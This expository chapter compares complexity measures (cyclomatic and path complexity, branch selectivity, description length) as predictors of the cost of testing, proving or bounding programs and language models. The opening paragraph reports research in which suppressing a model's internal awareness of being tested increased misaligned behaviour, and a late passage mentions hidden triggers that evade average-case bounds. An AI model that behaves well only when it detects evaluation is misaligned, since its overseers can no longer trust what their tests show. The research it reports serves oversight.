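The essay says that coarse predictions may be possible but will probably be limited in scope. A commenter replied that such predictions may be the ones that matter. Nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will beat them. Similarly, researchers might find the part of a model that detects whether it is being tested, change that part's output, and see whether the model starts to behave badly. The commenter thought this example unrealistically optimistic in 2022, but by 2025 Anthropic's investigators were doing something close to it. They report in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that when they suppressed the model's internal representations of test awareness, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases.

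## Which measures of complexity predict the cost of assurance

It would help to know in advance how much work it will take to test a program, prove it correct or read a network's mechanisms. Since the early 1970s, software engineers have proposed hundreds of measures that can be calculated from a program's text and used as forecasts. But a measure that predicts how many faults a program contains may be useless for predicting how hard it is to show that there are none.

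### Counting decisions

The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. To calculate it, an engineer draws the program as a flow graph, with a box for each group of instructions that always run together and an arrow for each possible step from one box to another. If a procedure's graph has e arrows and n boxes, its cyclomatic complexity is

e − n + 2.

For ordinary code, cyclomatic complexity equals the number of two-way decisions plus one. The one-line adding program scores 1, and the procedure "largest", which has a loop and a comparison, scores 3. To take every branch in both directions at least once, a tester never needs more tests than the score.

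McCabe suggested that programmers divide up any procedure that scores more than 10. Bultan's *Software Complexity, Path Complexity, and Branch Selectivity* reproduces a later scale, from 2008, on which McCabe rated anything above 50 as "untestable". The program that adds 1 or 2 at each of a hundred branches scores 101, yet a model checker can easily verify the upper limit on its total.

In *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, Shepperd (1988) pointed out that a procedure without decisions scores 1 however long it is. Dividing a program into procedures also raises its total score, although programmers do this to make programs simpler. If someone splits a procedure that scores 20 into four procedures without removing repeated code, their scores add up to 23.

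### Predicting faults

A crude measure can still be useful if it predicts something that matters. Shepperd reviewed studies of how well cyclomatic complexity predicted errors, development time and programmers' ability to recall code, and found the results erratic. In more than a third of the studies, counting lines of code worked better. A study of 165 procedures from the Unix operating system found a strong link between cyclomatic complexity and errors, but the researchers seem to have left out every procedure that had no errors. In another study, the number of errors per thousand lines fell as cyclomatic complexity rose.

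Longer code usually contains more decisions, so if procedures with many decisions have more faults, the reason may just be their length. It Will Never Work in Theory's *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (2011) describes how Khaled El Emam and colleagues separated the two effects for classes, the units into which programmers divide object-oriented programs. Once they allowed for the number of lines, the other metrics they studied did not predict faults.

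*Beyond Lines of Code* (Herraiz and Hassan, in Oram and Wilson's *Making Software*, 2010) compared the metrics with line counts instead of faults. In C files other than header files, which contain declarations but no working code, every complexity metric was so closely correlated with the number of lines that it added no information. Lalouche (2017) looked for independent factors behind a large set of metrics and checked whether the same factors appeared in other projects. Only size did, and the other factors were not even consistent between versions of the same project.

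Some researchers still defend cyclomatic complexity as a measure distinct from line count. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, measured 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. Line count accounted for only 40% of the variation in cyclomatic complexity in Java and 44% in C. When they added up the scores of all the procedures in each file, the figures rose to 73% and 70%. A file with more procedures has more lines and more decisions, so studies of whole files tend to make the two measures look more alike than they are. Among the longest 1% of Java methods, those with at least 77 lines, line count accounted for only 21% of the variation.

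Cyclomatic complexity therefore provides information that a line count does not, particularly for long procedures. But Landman and colleagues did not test whether this extra information predicts faults, so it may not be useful.

Sam Pierce, who teaches software engineering, defended the metric on other grounds in an exchange of letters with Jorge Aranda and Greg Wilson, published as *Software Engineering* (2012). Pierce argued that removing a line doesn't make a program simpler, whereas removing a logical operator does. Aranda and Wilson replied that a high line count is a symptom of complexity, and that treating the symptom doesn't cure the disease. They called line counts imperfect but thought the other measures just as problematic.

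Some engineers doubt that a single number is enough to measure complexity. *Making Software Metrics Useful* (2026) says that cyclomatic complexity measures at most one aspect of it, and recommends combining several indicators, as psychologists do when they measure personality. Tockey (2018), in *McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud*, calls complexity a vector and warns that a programmer who splits up a procedure to lower its score may only move the complexity into the connections between the pieces. Proofs take more work when those connections are wide.

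Size helps somewhat in predicting the cost of assurance because more code usually means more faults, but the relationship is loose. In *Complexity metrics significance for defects*, Shah and Morisio examined 27,734 modules from 38 projects and found no strong positive correlation between faults and the 18 complexity metrics they studied.

An estimate of how many faults exist is also of little use in predicting whether anyone can find them or rule them out. If programs of a certain kind have five faults per thousand lines, a 100,000-line program would have about 500, but testers will soon find most of them if each one causes a crash in ordinary use. The ten-line adder that goes wrong at one secret second has a single fault and a cyclomatic complexity of 2, yet black-box testers could work for centuries without finding the fault.

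### Counting paths

Other measures are meant to predict how much work a particular method will take. *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs* (Bang, Aydin and Bultan, 2015) proposes one for testing every path. A program with a loop may have infinitely many paths, so path complexity is the number of paths that go from start to finish in at most n steps, as a function of n. The function's fastest-growing term shows whether the number of paths stays constant, grows polynomially or grows exponentially.

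The calculation starts from the flow graph. Let T be a table with a 1 in row i and column j if an arrow leads from box i to box j, and a 0 otherwise. Raising T to the nth power as a matrix gives the number of routes of exactly n steps between any two boxes. If an arrow is added from the finish to itself, shorter routes to the finish can be extended to n steps by repeating that arrow, so the count includes every route there of up to n steps. Algebra then gives a formula for these counts, so the routes don't have to be listed.

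For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. Each round takes four steps in the flow graph and follows one of two branches, depending on which number is larger. A run of n steps contains about n/4 rounds, so the number of paths grows like 2<sup>n/4</sup>, or about 1.19<sup>n</sup>.

Bang and colleagues applied their tool to about 177,000 methods from widely used Java libraries. About 60% of the methods had only one path, and in about 5% the number of paths grew exponentially with the number of steps, n. Two methods had the same cyclomatic complexity, 8, but the number of paths grew like n<sup>3</sup> in one and 3<sup>n</sup> in the other. At 20 steps, n<sup>3</sup> is 8,000 and 3<sup>n</sup> is about 3.5 billion.

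*Metrinome* (Bessler, Cordova and colleagues, 2021) tested whether path complexity predicts the behaviour of KLEE, a symbolic execution tool. KLEE runs a program on symbols that stand for unknown inputs. When a branch could go either way, KLEE follows both routes, and a solver checks whether any input could lead down each one. Bessler and colleagues ran KLEE on 29 short C functions with increasing depth limits and fitted a curve to the number of paths it explored. Some of their results appear below.

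| Function | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Growth predicted by path complexity | Growth in paths explored by KLEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the greatest of three numbers | 9 | 5 | constant | constant |
| Checks whether a list is sorted | 9 | 3 | n | n |
| Finds the highest number in a list | 8 | 3 | 1.17<sup>n</sup> | 1.41<sup>n</sup> |
| Finds a greatest common divisor | 11 | 3 | 1.19<sup>n</sup> | 1.41<sup>n</sup> |
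| Calculates Fibonacci numbers | 16 | 3 | 1.15<sup>n</sup> | n |
| Sorts a list (heap sort) | 62 | 20 | 1.41<sup>n</sup> | 1.72<sup>n</sup> |

Path complexity predicted the right kind of growth for 22 of the 29 functions, and faster growth than KLEE showed for the other seven. It can overestimate because it counts every route through the flow graph, including those that no input could cause. The bases of the exponentials differ because KLEE measures depth in branches, not steps. Each round of Euclid's method has two branches, which gives 2<sup>n/2</sup>, or 1.41<sup>n</sup>. Calculating path complexity was faster than running KLEE for 28 of the functions, and about 49 times faster on average.

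Neither line count nor cyclomatic complexity would have given this forecast. The function with the second-most decisions in the table has a constant number of paths, while the shortest function has exponentially many. However, 29 small textbook functions are a limited test, and the tool would miss paths inside called functions because it treats each call as a single step.

Path complexity also predicts only how much work it takes to explore paths. The function that finds the highest number in a list does the same job as "largest", which has a short proof. An engineer who used path complexity to estimate the work in that proof would be badly misled.

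A related measure, branch selectivity, is the share of possible values that satisfy a branch's condition. It predicts how hard it is to reach a particular line by random testing. If a program crashes when a 32-bit input equals zero, the branch that leads to the crash has a selectivity of 1 in 2<sup>32</sup>. Multiplying the selectivities along a path gives a rough estimate of how often random inputs will follow it.

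Bultan gives the example of a short program that does its main work only if the input begins with DOC and later contains ATT. Each of these six characters must match one specific value out of 256, so only about one random input in 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> has them all. A random testing tool failed to produce such an input in an hour, but an analysis of the program's branches found the rare path and constructed an input for it within a minute. On a standard set of test programs, the branch analysis was about 96% accurate at telling hard-to-reach lines from easy ones. It requires the code, but someone who has it could use the analysis to notice the adder's secret second, since that branch has a selectivity of 1 in 2<sup>64</sup>.

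Path complexity may also help predict how much effort human reviewers need. Bultan cites a brain-scanning study in which every metric analysed except McCabe's usefully predicted how hard code is to understand. In a later study, path complexity correlated more closely than any other metric with several signs of effort, including the time people needed to understand the code.

### Description length

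Neural networks have few explicit branches to count, so learning theorists often use description length, the number of bits in the shortest known encoding of a system. This can be far smaller than the system's file. The stored table of 65,536 sums has the same description length as a one-line program that generates it, plus the instruction to run that program. Adding a million neurons connected through weights of zero increases the description length by almost nothing, because a few words describe them all. No method can always find the shortest possible encoding, but any successful compression gives an upper limit on its length.

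Description length matters because it limits how far a model's performance on its training data can mislead. Suppose a model has an L-bit description, in a code fixed before training, and developers trained it on n independent random examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − d,

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n).

The training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong, and the true error is the share it would get wrong among all examples from the same source.

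The derivation of the formula starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result. For one model chosen in advance, the probability that its error on n random examples is lower than its true error by ε or more is at most e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Training chooses the model after seeing the examples, so it might choose one whose error on them is low only by chance. At most 2<sup>L</sup> models have descriptions of L bits, so the probability that any of them has an error on the examples that far below its true error is at most 2<sup>L</sup>e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Setting this bound equal to d and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

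With 100 million examples and 95% confidence, a million-bit description adds about 0.06 to the bound on the error rate. To add only 0.01, the description would have to fit into about 29,000 bits, which is less than four kilobytes. A billion 16-bit parameters, counted without compression, add more than 7, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The large term does not support the argument from size, because it appears only when the same examples are used both to choose the model and to test it. If a tester uses fresh examples, the model is fixed in advance and L drops out of the formula. With 100 million fresh examples, the added error is about 0.0001 for a model of any size.

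The comparison is clearest when the model makes no mistakes on its examples. The same reasoning then rules out a true error of p or more if

n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / p.

When L is zero, this is the zero-failure bound for random testing. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence then takes about 3,000 fresh examples, but a developer who relies on the training data needs about 690 million examples to do the same for a million-bit model.

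### Bounds for language models

For years, bounds of this kind were useless for language models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first that were better than random guessing. They started from random weights and let training change them only in ways that a much shorter list of numbers could describe, so anyone with the starting weights and the list could rebuild the whole model.

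A restricted model with 124 million parameters had a guarantee that its first guess at the next piece of text would be wrong at most 96.4% of the time. Its best hundred guesses were guaranteed to all miss the right piece at most 58.3% of the time, compared with 99.8% for random guesses. The restricted model often wrote ungrammatical sentences. A model of the same size trained without the restriction predicted text much better but had no useful guarantee.

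Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues concluded that larger models have better bounds. Their evidence is mixed.

| Parameters | Guaranteed limit on wrong first guesses | Guaranteed limit on average loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 96.41% | 12.12 |
| 354 million | 95.99% | 11.96 |
| 458 million | 96.69% | 11.95 |
| 773 million | 96.17% | 12.10 |
| 849 million | 96.51% | 12.01 |

The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the text that came next, so lower is better. Random guessing would score 15.62. All the larger models have slightly better bounds on the loss than the smallest, but the bounds on wrong guesses show no clear trend. The researchers tuned the smallest model more thoroughly, which may hide some benefit of scale. Even so, the bounds hardly changed as the number of parameters grew almost sevenfold, because the descriptions did not grow in proportion.

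What the models had learned mattered more. Shuffling the words within each training text made the bounds worse, and the limit on wrong first guesses was no longer better than chance. The architecture was the same, but the shuffled data had less structure for a short description to capture.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, extended the bounds to LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that writes fluent text. They counted each token, a word or word fragment, as a separate example, whereas the earlier bounds had counted whole documents. They rounded each weight to between two and four bits. At two bits per weight, the weights take up 140 billion bits, while the training data they used contained 1.2 trillion tokens. The formula then gives an added term of about 0.2 times the range of possible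 losses, compared with nearly 0.6 times at 16 bits per weight. Whether a description is too large therefore depends on the amount of data.

As Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues compressed models further, the models lost memorised facts sooner than the ability to recognise patterns. A list of unrelated facts, like a table of random numbers, can't be compressed much.

These guarantees cover much less than an assessor would want. The bound for LLaMA2-70B applies only to beginnings of text that occurred in the training data, with the next token drawn afresh, so it doesn't cover new prompts. The earlier bounds do cover new documents, but only from the same source as the training documents. Both kinds of bound concern the average quality of predictions, so a model could do well on them and still give dangerous advice once in a thousand conversations, or contain a trigger that occurs nowhere in the data.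 The loss also measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, not whether its replies are honest or safe.

### Matching the measure to the method

An assessor therefore has to choose a method before choosing a measure of complexity. The table matches each method to the measure that best predicts its cost. In the last column, "size" means lines of code for ordinary programs and the number of parameters for neural networks.

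| Method | What mainly drives the cost | Access needed | Is size a fair proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing to bound a failure rate | Target failure rate | Outputs, for inputs drawn from the operational profile | No, though each run of a larger model costs more |
| Black-box testing to rule out hidden triggers | Surplus states | Outputs, a way to reset the system, and a cap on its states | No |
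| Exploring every path, as KLEE does | Path complexity | Code | No |
| Model checking and SAT solving | How much information passes between parts or steps | Code or circuit design | No |
| Proving that a program meets its specification | Size of the specification and coupling between parts | Code | Roughly, if the parts are similar and their interfaces narrow |
| Relying on a machine-checked proof | Length of the statement and its definitions | The statement, its definitions and the proof file | No, though long proofs need more computing to check |
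| Proving local robustness | Unstable neurons and how tight the bounds are | Weights | Weakly, mostly through memory and the time per case |
| Turning a mechanistic explanation into a guarantee | How much of the network the explanation leaves out | Weights and activations | Weakly, since larger networks usually have more parts to explain |
| Bounding errors from training data alone | Description length relative to the amount of data | Weights and training data | Only if the weights can't be compressed |
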